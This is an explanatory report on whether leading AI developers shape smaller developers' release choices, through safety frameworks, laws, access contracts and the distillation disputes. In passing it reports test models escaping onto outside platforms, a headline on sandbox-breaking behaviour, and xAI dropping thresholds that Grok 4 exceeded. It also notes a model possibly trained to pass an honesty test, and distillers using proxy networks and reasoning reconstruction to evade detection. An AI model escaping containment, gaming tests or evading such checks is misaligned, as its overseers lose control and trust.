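# Whether a few frontier developers discipline the release choices of smaller AI developers

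## Leaders, followers and what it means to discipline a release

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and a larger group of developers reaches similar capabilities some months later. The leading companies sometimes judge a new model too dangerous for general use. They may withhold it, offer it only to chosen customers, or add safeguards that limit harmful use, such as trained refusals, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and checks on users. These precautions do less good once another developer offers the same capability without them. Their value therefore depends partly on whether the followers adjust their own releases in response and hold back their own risky models.

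### Who leads and who follows

A leader, or frontier developer, is a company whose best model is at or near the highest measured capability at the time. A follower is a developer whose best model trails the leaders', whatever the company's size or country.

In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are leaders by almost any measure. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that all three released new flagships within a ten-day period in November: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These models have similar scores on the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis maintains. Fable 5.2 scores 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, put Neon at 61, one point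 behind Astra.

The followers are more scattered. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI has the strongest model of the group, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 46 in the October edition of the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, also from Chinese developers, each scored 32. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in November, also ranks behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. The phone maker Xiaomi develops the MiMo models, and the French company Mistral launched Mistral Large 4 in October. The American start-up Reflection released its first model, Beam, that same week. *海外开源模型重新提速* (褚, 2026) placed Beam about a generation behind the newest Chinese models.

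Several of these followers are very large companies. "Smaller" here refers to capability and to influence over how the industry handles risky models, and company size is a poor guide to either. Amazon's Ergo model, for example, trailed the leaders by 175 days at release, according to a count by the researcher Sebastian Raschka that HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) summarised.

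Meta and xAI are harder to place. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted Meta with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a tally of the year's major models, while TecAdmin wrote of "all three big US labs" and left Meta out. The October index partly supports both. Meta's Muse Wonder scored best on one of the nine tests, which covered knowledge work, but Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places overall and Google came next. xAI, now also called SpaceXAI, led none of the nine tests. It has since released Grok 4.7, and CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* listed xAI among the major developers. Both companies have the money and public profile of leaders, but on measured capability they look closer to the best followers.

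A developer's position also depends on how it is measured. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October so that most of it rests on private questions or held-out answers, the gap between the overall leader and the best open-weights model widened from 3 points to 12. Results diverge even more on individual tests. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* printed a comparison in which Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 65.7 to 58.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at the command line. Kimi lost by 74.7 to 100 on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and scored less than half as much as Astra on another, ExploitGym. These differences matter a good deal for questions about release, because leaders usually hold a model back over a particular dangerous skill, and a developer that is level with the frontier in office work can be well behind it in hacking.

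### The forms of release

Training a model and releasing it are different decisions. A pause in training delays the models a company will have later, while a release decision determines who may use the ones it already has. OpenAI made both kinds of decision in the autumn of 2026, when it temporarily paused training of its most capable systems and scrapped the release of one update to Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported.

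A release is any step that lets people outside the developer use a model. Before a release, only employees and the company's own systems run the model, and the developer can stop at any moment. This internal use has its own risks. Bloomberg mentions incidents in which test versions of models from the two leading start-ups got into outside online platforms, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, has a separate section on internal deployment.

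The narrowest kind of release goes to selected testers or customers, whom the developer can identify and whose accounts it can close. Restricted release includes this and also wide release of a model with its riskiest functions switched off. Anthropic used both at once in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users, while organisations that want Mythos must apply through a verification programme.

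A hosted service lets the general public, or anyone who pays, use a model through an app or a programming interface, while the model stays on machines the developer controls. The developer can therefore change the safeguards after launch. When the classifiers on Anthropic's Fable block a request about hacking or biology, an older Claude model answers instead, and Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with version 5.2 than with version 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The developer can also withdraw the whole model, though it cannot get back the text that users have already collected. Government directives have taken Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market in the past, according to Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026).

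Open weights are the least reversible form of release. The developer publishes the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can run and alter it. The training data and methods usually stay private, so open weights are not open source in the older sense. In GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, points out that a user can alter such a model in private and go on using an old version after the developer has found a serious flaw. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made much the same argument in July 2026. His company sells closed access and has an interest in the conclusion, but it is still true that a developer cannot recall published weights. Hardware limits who can run these models in practice. CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) reports that the files of Kimi K3.1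 Pro take up about 1.56 terabytes and need a server with something like eight of Nvidia's specialised processors. An ordinary home user could not run it, but a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group could.

Models often pass through several of these forms. Anthropic limited its first Mythos model to a handful of organisations and was selling a safeguarded public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service in late October and published the weights twelve days later. A leader's example could in principle affect the release date, the breadth of access, the safeguards, or the decision not to release the weights.

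Followers can also gain abilities from leaders through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A follower with access to a leader's hosted service can send it millions of requests and train on the responses to reproduce some of the stronger model's abilities. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of distilling American models. Moonshot denied it, and GZERO Media reported that several researchers doubted whether the accusation was technically plausible.

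A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. OpenAI's framework has levels that include High and Critical. The company placed both GPT-6.2 models at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, and set tighter limits on risky requests to match. A framework may also contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model without them.

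### Discipline as a causal claim

A leader disciplines a release when its conduct causes a follower to release later, less widely or with more safeguards than the follower otherwise would. A follower's caution some time after a leader holds a model back is not enough to show this causation. That sequence is easy to find, and it has at least three other possible explanations.

A follower may release no dangerous models because it lacks the capability to build them. When the Chinese company Tencent announced its Hy4 model in November 2026, its security teams reported no marked risk in the model's ability to attack computer systems. CafeF reports that Hy4 scored 30.4 out of 100 on a test of designing biology experiments, clearly below the leading models. If those results are right, Tencent had little to hold back in these two fields, and we could not infer its attitude to risk from an absence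 of dangerous releases.

The follower may instead be obeying a law. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed that developers obtain government approval before they share frontier models and some other technologies internationally. The proposal is not yet law, and Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, note that it provides for automatic approval of open-source technologies. But if officials one day used such a rule to stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, an observer who looked only at the release record might attribute the decision to the example of Anthropic or OpenAI.

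The follower may also have reached the same decision independently. In August Alibaba said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its first such offer for its top series, but three months later it kept Qwen4-Max closed. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* reads this as a commercial move, because Alibaba sells the preview only by monthly subscription, together with its coding and office tools, and wants customers to stay inside that bundle. From outside, the same decision resembles following the American leaders. Reflection's case is more ambiguous. It said it would publish Beam's weights after a final round of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Its founders came from Google DeepMind and may have brought the habit with them, but a young company that hopes to sell to large firms would have reason to test its model anyway.

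When a lack of capability or a law delays a follower's release, a leader may have created that obstacle. If a leader keeps a model off the public market, followers cannot distil it, and their own models may arrive later as a result. If a leader lobbies successfully for a licensing rule, followers that obey the rule are responding indirectly to the leader. Both cases meet the definition of discipline, since the leader's conduct caused the delay, but neither involves restraint by the follower, if restraint means a developer's own choice to delay, limit or cancel a release or a training run because of its risks. Restraint can also occur without discipline, when a follower holds back a dangerous model that it would have held back whatever the leaders did, so evidence that followers are sometimes careful is weak evidence that leaders made them careful.

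A leader disciplines a follower's release if the follower would have released its model differently had the leader acted differently. Suppose a leader limits a model with strong hacking skills to vetted customers in the spring, and a follower does the same with a comparable model in the autumn. The leader disciplined that release if the follower would have put its model on general sale had the leader done so, but not if the follower's lawyers would have insisted on vetting anyway.

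The alternative needs to be specific, such as the leader releasing a model it actually withheld, or publishing no safety framework when it actually published one. Nobody observes these alternatives, so the evidence has to be indirect. Useful evidence includes the follower's stated reasons and whether it changed course soon after the leader acted. It is more useful to know whether the follower relaxed when the leader did, or whether similar developers with fewer ties to the leader behaved in the same way. A stated reason on its own is fairly weak evidence, since a company can cite safety for a decision made to save money.

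A leader's restraint can also make followers less cautious. If a leader withholds a model, a follower might release sooner or more widely to win the customers left unserved.

### Two directions of influence

Followers also influence leaders. A follower that offers a comparable model without safeguards makes a leader's caution more commercially costly and less useful, and the leader may loosen its own rules in response. The competitor clause provides for this possibility in a framework. Followers are large enough commercially to exert such pressure. Open-weight models handled 56% of the text on a service that the software company Vercel runs to route requests between models in August 2026, up from less than 10% the previous December, according to figures 褚 cites.

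Both kinds of influence can operate at once, so a change made by both leaders and followers does not show who influenced whom. Leaders also react to each other. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and Bloomberg describes the two companies as locked in a heated battle for business customers. A leader that relaxes its safeguards may be responding to its closest rival rather than to any follower.

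There are three main views of how leaders and followers affect each other's releases. The first is that followers adopt the leaders' standards, because customers, employees and governments come to expect frameworks, tests and staged releases from any serious developer. The second is that leaders constrain followers through power, since they control access to the strongest models and have a large say in government rules. The third is that followers release anyway, and that their releases weaken the leaders' own restraint.

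## The case that followers adopt the standards leaders set

Anthropic calls the mechanism behind this view a "race to the top". The company published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) later said it had expected the announcement to encourage rivals to introduce similar policies, which would in time become voluntary industry standards or inform laws. It expected some later safeguards to be too demanding for one company alone, and hoped that by then other developers and governments would see the danger clearly enough to act together. Anthropic still lists "exportable" among the qualities it wants in its risk governance.

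Until someone has tried a safeguard, a developer that does not want it can plausibly claim it would ruin the product. That claim is harder to believe once a leading developer has adopted the safeguard and stayed in business. Anthropic's main example is its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which its policy required once a model might help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. The company built classifiers that screen both what users ask and what the model answers. It activated the protections in May 2025 and reports that it could do so alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". This is Anthropic's account of its own costs, but the company did keep selling the models.

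Rivals that lack the safeguard then come under pressure from customers, employees, journalists and legislators. Businesses that build products on a model take on some of its legal and operational risks, so they have a reason to compare suppliers. Skilled researchers can choose where to work, and some organise across company lines. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 asking Washington to support an international means of slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The petition was about the pace of development, not release, but it shows that staff are willing to embarrass their employers over safety. Journalists can rank companies on safety, and legislators can ask why a company says it can't take a precaution that its competitor already takes.

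If leaders' standards influence other developers at all, they should influence followers fairly strongly. A leader has to invent a safeguard and find out what it costs, while a follower can copy a published design. *Published company policies*, a page kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, offers a draft framework written for "pre-frontier" developers. A follower that wants corporate customers also needs to build a reputation, and adopting a framework is a cheap way to look like an established supplier.

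Followers can also influence leaders. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are more effective, provided the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund welcomed this promise in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the Centre for the Governance of AI's research blog, and urged other companies to copy it.

### How one company's policy spread

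Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its weights as the model reached set levels of capability. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Williams and Freund count eleven companies in all that followed Anthropic, and write that many modelled their frameworks on its policy.

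The borrowed structure is better evidence of influence than the order of events, because companies that had reached the same conclusion independently would probably have written more varied documents. But some of the resemblance may come from METR, which introduced the idea of such a policy in 2023, before Anthropic piloted the first one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI or Google might therefore have taken up the idea even if Anthropic had not.

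Governments spread the practice to smaller developers. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more joined later. Nine followers have published their frameworks, all after the summit: Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI, the Canadian company Cohere, South Korea's Naver, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and the American coding start-up Magic. They may have been following the leaders' example, but they were also meeting a commitment they had made in front of several governments.

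Eight other signatories had not fully kept the commitment by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: Mistral, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework limited to AI that runs on devices. Moonshot AI, the strongest of the followers, never signed, and neither did DeepSeek or Alibaba.

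Parts of the practice then became law. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and a developer can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice, completed in July 2025. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that, among other things, defines measurable tiers of risk for each danger, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

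The followers split over the Code. When the European Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral had signed all of it, as had Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the part that matters most for dangerous releases. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. Refusal does not exempt a company from the Act, since the Code is only one way to demonstrate compliance. Mistral is an encouraging case for the race to the top because it signed the Code after failing to publish the framework it had promised in Seoul, though it may have had more reason to fear a European regulator than to honour a voluntary promise.

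California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The full requirements apply only to developers that exceed both a set amount of training computation and $500 million in annual revenue, so many small followers are exempt from them. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

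### What the followers' frameworks contain

METR recorded which of several elements each of the twelve frameworks published by the end of 2025 included. The following counts split its results between the three leaders and the nine followers.

| Element of the framework | Leaders (of 3) | Followers (of 9) | Followers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 3 | 9 | None |
| Security for model weights | 3 | 8 | Naver |
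| Capability thresholds | 3 | 6 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 3 | 6 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 3 | 5 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities | 3 | 4 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

All nine followers describe some safeguards, but three give no conditions under which they would stop a deployment. Those conditions are the part of a framework that bears most directly on a risky release. Fewer than half of the followers commit to testing that would reveal whether a model had become dangerous.

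*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed how much each company had committed to, whereas METR recorded only whether an element was present. The researchers work at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher made the first assessment in each area, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

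Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, an average of 29%. The nine followers averaged 16%. G42 scored highest among them at 24%, although SaferAI had helped write its framework, and Meta came next at 21%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

All the companies scored low, partly because SaferAI chose an ambitious standard, so the scores are more useful for comparing companies. G42 and Meta both scored above Google DeepMind, which shows that leading in capability does not guarantee firmer commitments and that some followers have done more than copy the weakest leader. A company that adopted the best provisions from across the twelve documents would score 54%. Rivals had therefore already published most of the practices a follower would need for a much better framework, but two years of imitation had not spread them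 very far.

### How followers act on their promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as adversarial testing, reporting and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's public documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had met them. OpenAI satisfied 83% of the indicators, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. No other company scored above 53%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%.

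Companies that signed in the first round, in July 2023, averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed that September. The paper suggests that the first group's business practices may already have fitted the commitments better. If so, signing did more to identify careful companies than to change the others. The gap also somewhat overstates the followers' failings, because several low scorers, such as Adobe and Palantir, do not mainly develop large models, and some commitments suit them badly. Companies also got no credit for meeting a commitment if they published no evidence of it.

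The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of the current followers and is explicitly meant to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The institute, an American think tank concerned with AI risk, graded nine companies in July 2026 on six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven outside researchers and governance experts set the grades, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

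All six followers ranked below the three leaders, in the order Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The last three failed, with xAI scoring 0.65 and DeepSeek 0.47, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. They come from the United States, China and Europe respectively, so it is hard to attribute the failures to one country's culture or laws.

The changes since the previous edition are mixed. In December 2025, xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba each received a D or D-minus, according to Fortune (2025). By July, Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth, xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, and both xAI and DeepSeek had dropped to an F. A race to the top would narrow the gap between leaders and followers over time, but in these seven months it narrowed for one large follower and widened for two others. Seven months is a short period, and the seven-person panel's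 grading will vary somewhat between editions.

Reputational pressure also works only on companies that care about their grade. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing models (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). Some of the precautions expected of a hosted service do make little sense for a company that publishes open weights, but testing a model before releasing its weights makes as much sense for Mistral as for any other developer, and probably more. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report on open-weight models from a Brussels think tank, found that Mistral had provided only a system for moderating users' inputs, without further testing of capabilities.

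The index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This is also evidence of imitation, because followers that take their standards from leaders should relax them when leaders do, and Meta, a follower, moved in the same direction. Williams and Freund feared that followers would do this when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. However, Meta faces much the same commercial pressures as the leaders, so it could have loosened its rules independently.

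### Joint bodies and shared pledges

If imitation alone is slow, a shared organisation might speed it up. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's staff consult members and publish technical reports on implementing safety frameworks, and members can exchange information about risks through it. Wang and colleagues gave only seven of the sixteen companies they assessed credit for belonging to a body that shares such information, mostly because of Forum membership.

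The six members were also the six highest scorers in that study, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the ten other companies. The Forum may have helped them improve, but its founders already had frameworks or large safety teams, and Amazon and Meta had been members for only about seven months by the study's evidence cutoff. By 2024 the Forum included three companies that count as followers on capability, all of them American and among the largest firms in the world. It had no Chinese developers or small start-ups as members.

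Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed to four layers of controls, including internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord has no penalties, and the Associated Press described it as an arrangement in which the companies police themselves. Half of the signatories are followers by measured capability. The most notable is xAI, which has stayed out of several other safety arrangements and had failed the Future of Life Institute's index two months earlier. But President Trump brought the companies together after a summer of publicised incidents, so xAI's signature is evidence that a president can secure such commitments and only weak evidence that Anthropic's example influenced anyone. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

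A clearer instance of matching happened in the same month. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay that called for the industry to pace its progress, and he committed Anthropic to taking in embedded evaluators, outside specialists who examine a company's models from inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the Indian news agency ANI reported. OpenAI was responding openly to a named commitment by its rival, which is about as direct as evidence of influence gets in this field, though it shows one leader influencing another. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that Amodei was right, but agreeing with an essay demands much less of a company than letting evaluators in.

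By then, outside evaluators from METR had already examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on catastrophic risk, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Meta was the one follower among them. Its participation fits its rise in the safety index and suggests that a very large follower with ambitions to lead may accept a leader's standard of scrutiny. Such access mostly concerns what a company trains and uses internally, and would affect a release only if the company acted on the evaluators' findings.

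### Whether a framework changes a release

A company can publish a framework and then release exactly the models it would have released without one. This is the main objection to the race to the top, and xAI is the best-documented example. Gallagher describes the case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI completed its framework in August 2025, six months late. The framework barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than half of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

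A similar problem arose with hacking. Stelling and colleagues note that an early draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded them on cybersecurity tests, and that the final version omitted them. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and the final framework in August, so it appears to have changed the framework to fit the model.

Grok 4.1 Thinking, a later release, is harder to interpret. It scored 49% on MASK, just below the limit. The limit may have led xAI to train a more honest model, in which case the framework affected what the company released. Or xAI may have trained the model until its score fell below the limit, with little change in how it behaves outside the test.

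Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released the weights of its most advanced model series in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own framework. Meta had not promised in the framework to publish one. It may have run every test in private and found nothing alarming, but nobody outside the company could check, and Meta cannot recall the weights.

The leaders have also bent their own rules. Gallagher argues that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards that its framework required at that level of cyber capability, and that Google launched an updated reasoning mode based on evaluations of an earlier model. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous, and Google said it had run additional safety tests. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which tracks violations, so her cases are all failures and can't be used to estimate how often companies keep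 their rules. They do show that the standard followers can copy leaves a fair amount of latitude.

However, Anthropic makes one claim about safeguards, not just documents. It says some other companies have implemented classifiers against biological weapons "in a similar vein" to its own. Such classifiers do change a release. But Anthropic does not name the companies, so they may all be other leaders.

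The better reply to the objection is that voluntary frameworks can later become law. Law tends to codify existing practice, because legislators who know less than the industry need a text to start from, and because companies that already follow a rule have little reason to fight it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Gallagher, who thinks the resulting laws are weak, agrees that lawmakers could pass something only by working with the industry's existing approach. On this view, it matters less that many early frameworks were thin, because voluntary adoption made frameworks normal and a legislature could then require them, even of developers that had never volunteered. xAI faced no legal penalty when it broke its honesty limit in August 2025, but under SB 53 a large developer that ignored a threshold in its own framework would risk a fine.

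The fine is small beside these companies' revenues, and penalizing developers for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply with SB 53 and kept its more detailed policy voluntary, an approach that followers can also copy.

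Codifying the standards still sets a minimum for followers, which imitation did not. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia could all publish frameworks without capability thresholds because nobody had the authority to reject them. The European Code and SB 53 both require thresholds, so any of the three companies covered by either would have to write some down, and a regulator could then check the company's released models against them.

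## The case that leaders constrain followers through access, contracts and law

Leaders can also delay a follower that has no interest in their safety standards. Followers depend on access to the strongest models, experienced researchers and advanced chips, and on the wording of laws, all of which leaders control or can influence. A leader that restricts this access or influences a law may make a follower release later or less widely.

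People who think leaders have this power disagree about whether to welcome it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of using safety rules to protect itself from competitors. Signatories of a July 2026 open letter feared that a few companies would end up controlling advanced AI. Anthropic wants tighter limits on Chinese developers that train on American models or use American chips.

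### Contracts, refusals to sell and acquisitions

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. A follower that keeps to these terms has to get its training data elsewhere, usually at greater expense. If it breaks them, it can lose its accounts, and the leader could in principle sue, though it would struggle to enforce a judgment against a company in Beijing.

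Anthropic also refuses to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives national security as the reason. The refusal made access more expensive and less reliable, but Chinese developers still got it through proxy services, which resell American models through networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic closed. The Chinese start-up MiniMax still launched the model it was training with Claude's help, so in that case the contract and the sales ban seem to have changed only the cost of the release.

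OpenAI used the same power on an American company, Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool that gives programmers access to several developers' models. SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, bought Cursor in 2026, and on 28 August OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. Losing a leader's models makes a coding tool less attractive to customers. But xAI does not need OpenAI's permission to release Grok, and it has continued to release new versions.

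A leader can remove a follower altogether by acquiring it or hiring its staff. In August 2024 Google hired the founders of Character.AI, a chatbot start-up that trained its own large models, and licensed the start-up's technology. Character.AI then relied more on models from other companies. The deal probably changed what the start-up later released, but Google was buying talent, and any effect on dangerous releases was incidental. A leader would struggle to do this to Alibaba or Meta, which are too large to buy and can match most salaries.

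### How leaders detect and block distillation

Distillation is the main way a follower benefits from a leader's work without the leader's consent. The follower can train its own model to imitate the stronger model's answers. It can also use the stronger model to generate practice tasks or grade its own model's attempts, and train on the results. Developers commonly use the same technique on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Fortune (2026) noted that it is hard to distinguish copying from standard industry practice.

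A single prompt from a distillation campaign can look like any other customer's, so Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill and sent from accounts that share payment methods or timing. It has built classifiers to recognise such traffic and shares technical details with other developers and cloud companies. It has also tightened checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that distillers most often exploited. In February 2026 it was still developing measures meant to make the model's answers less useful for training without making them less useful to ordinary customers.

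Leaders also hide their models' reasoning. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps make valuable training data because they show how to reach a result. When they are hidden, a distiller gets only the final answer or a summary. Followers have tried to get around this. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot later attempted something similar. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Researchers who spoke to The Stack found signs that some open-weight models had benefited from leaders' hidden reasoning, but stressed that they had no proof. Hiding the reasoning makes distillation harder, but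 there is no documented case in which this measure alone delayed a release.

### The distillation dispute

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract Claude's abilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share was under 1% of the total, so the accusation is not equally serious for each company.

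Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns with high confidence from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It matched some of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the claims. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee, according to Just Security. Anthropic used its post to argue that Chinese progress depended partly on American models and so did not show that chip controls had failed. It has an interest in this argument, since it competes with these companies and has long supported limits on chip sales to China.

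The accusations grew over the following months. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reported that Anthropic, in a letter to two senators on 10 June, attributed 28.8 million exchanges to people linked with Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. Those exchanges took place through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, at a rate of about 640,000 exchanges a day. By September Anthropic was citing nearly 200 million exchanges from suspected campaigns. Some of that increase may reflect better detection, but it also suggests that closing accounts had not discouraged the distillers much.

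On 22 July, shortly after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in a post that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the new model. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that he also accused Moonshot of building an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, and of using servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, some of them in Thailand. The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the United States could sanction foreign companies for stealing its technology. He claimed that officials were finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones.

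Moonshot told the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily* that K3 had improved because of original changes to its architecture, the model's internal design. Nvidia's chief executive also disagreed with the White House, though Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling chips (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Several researchers doubted that the accusation was technically plausible, and the dates give these doubts some support. Anthropic put Fable on general sale only in June, the government restricted it on 12 June, and K3 was out in July. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but not to build the underlying model.

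Later evidence makes it more likely that Moonshot did some distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, mentions an illicit distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model. In November an anonymous source familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's development, which would be unlikely if it had never relied on the technique. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters. Its denial could still be true in a narrower sense, because a company can distil other models and owe most of a new model's gains to its architecture. How much Fable contributed to K3 remains unknown.

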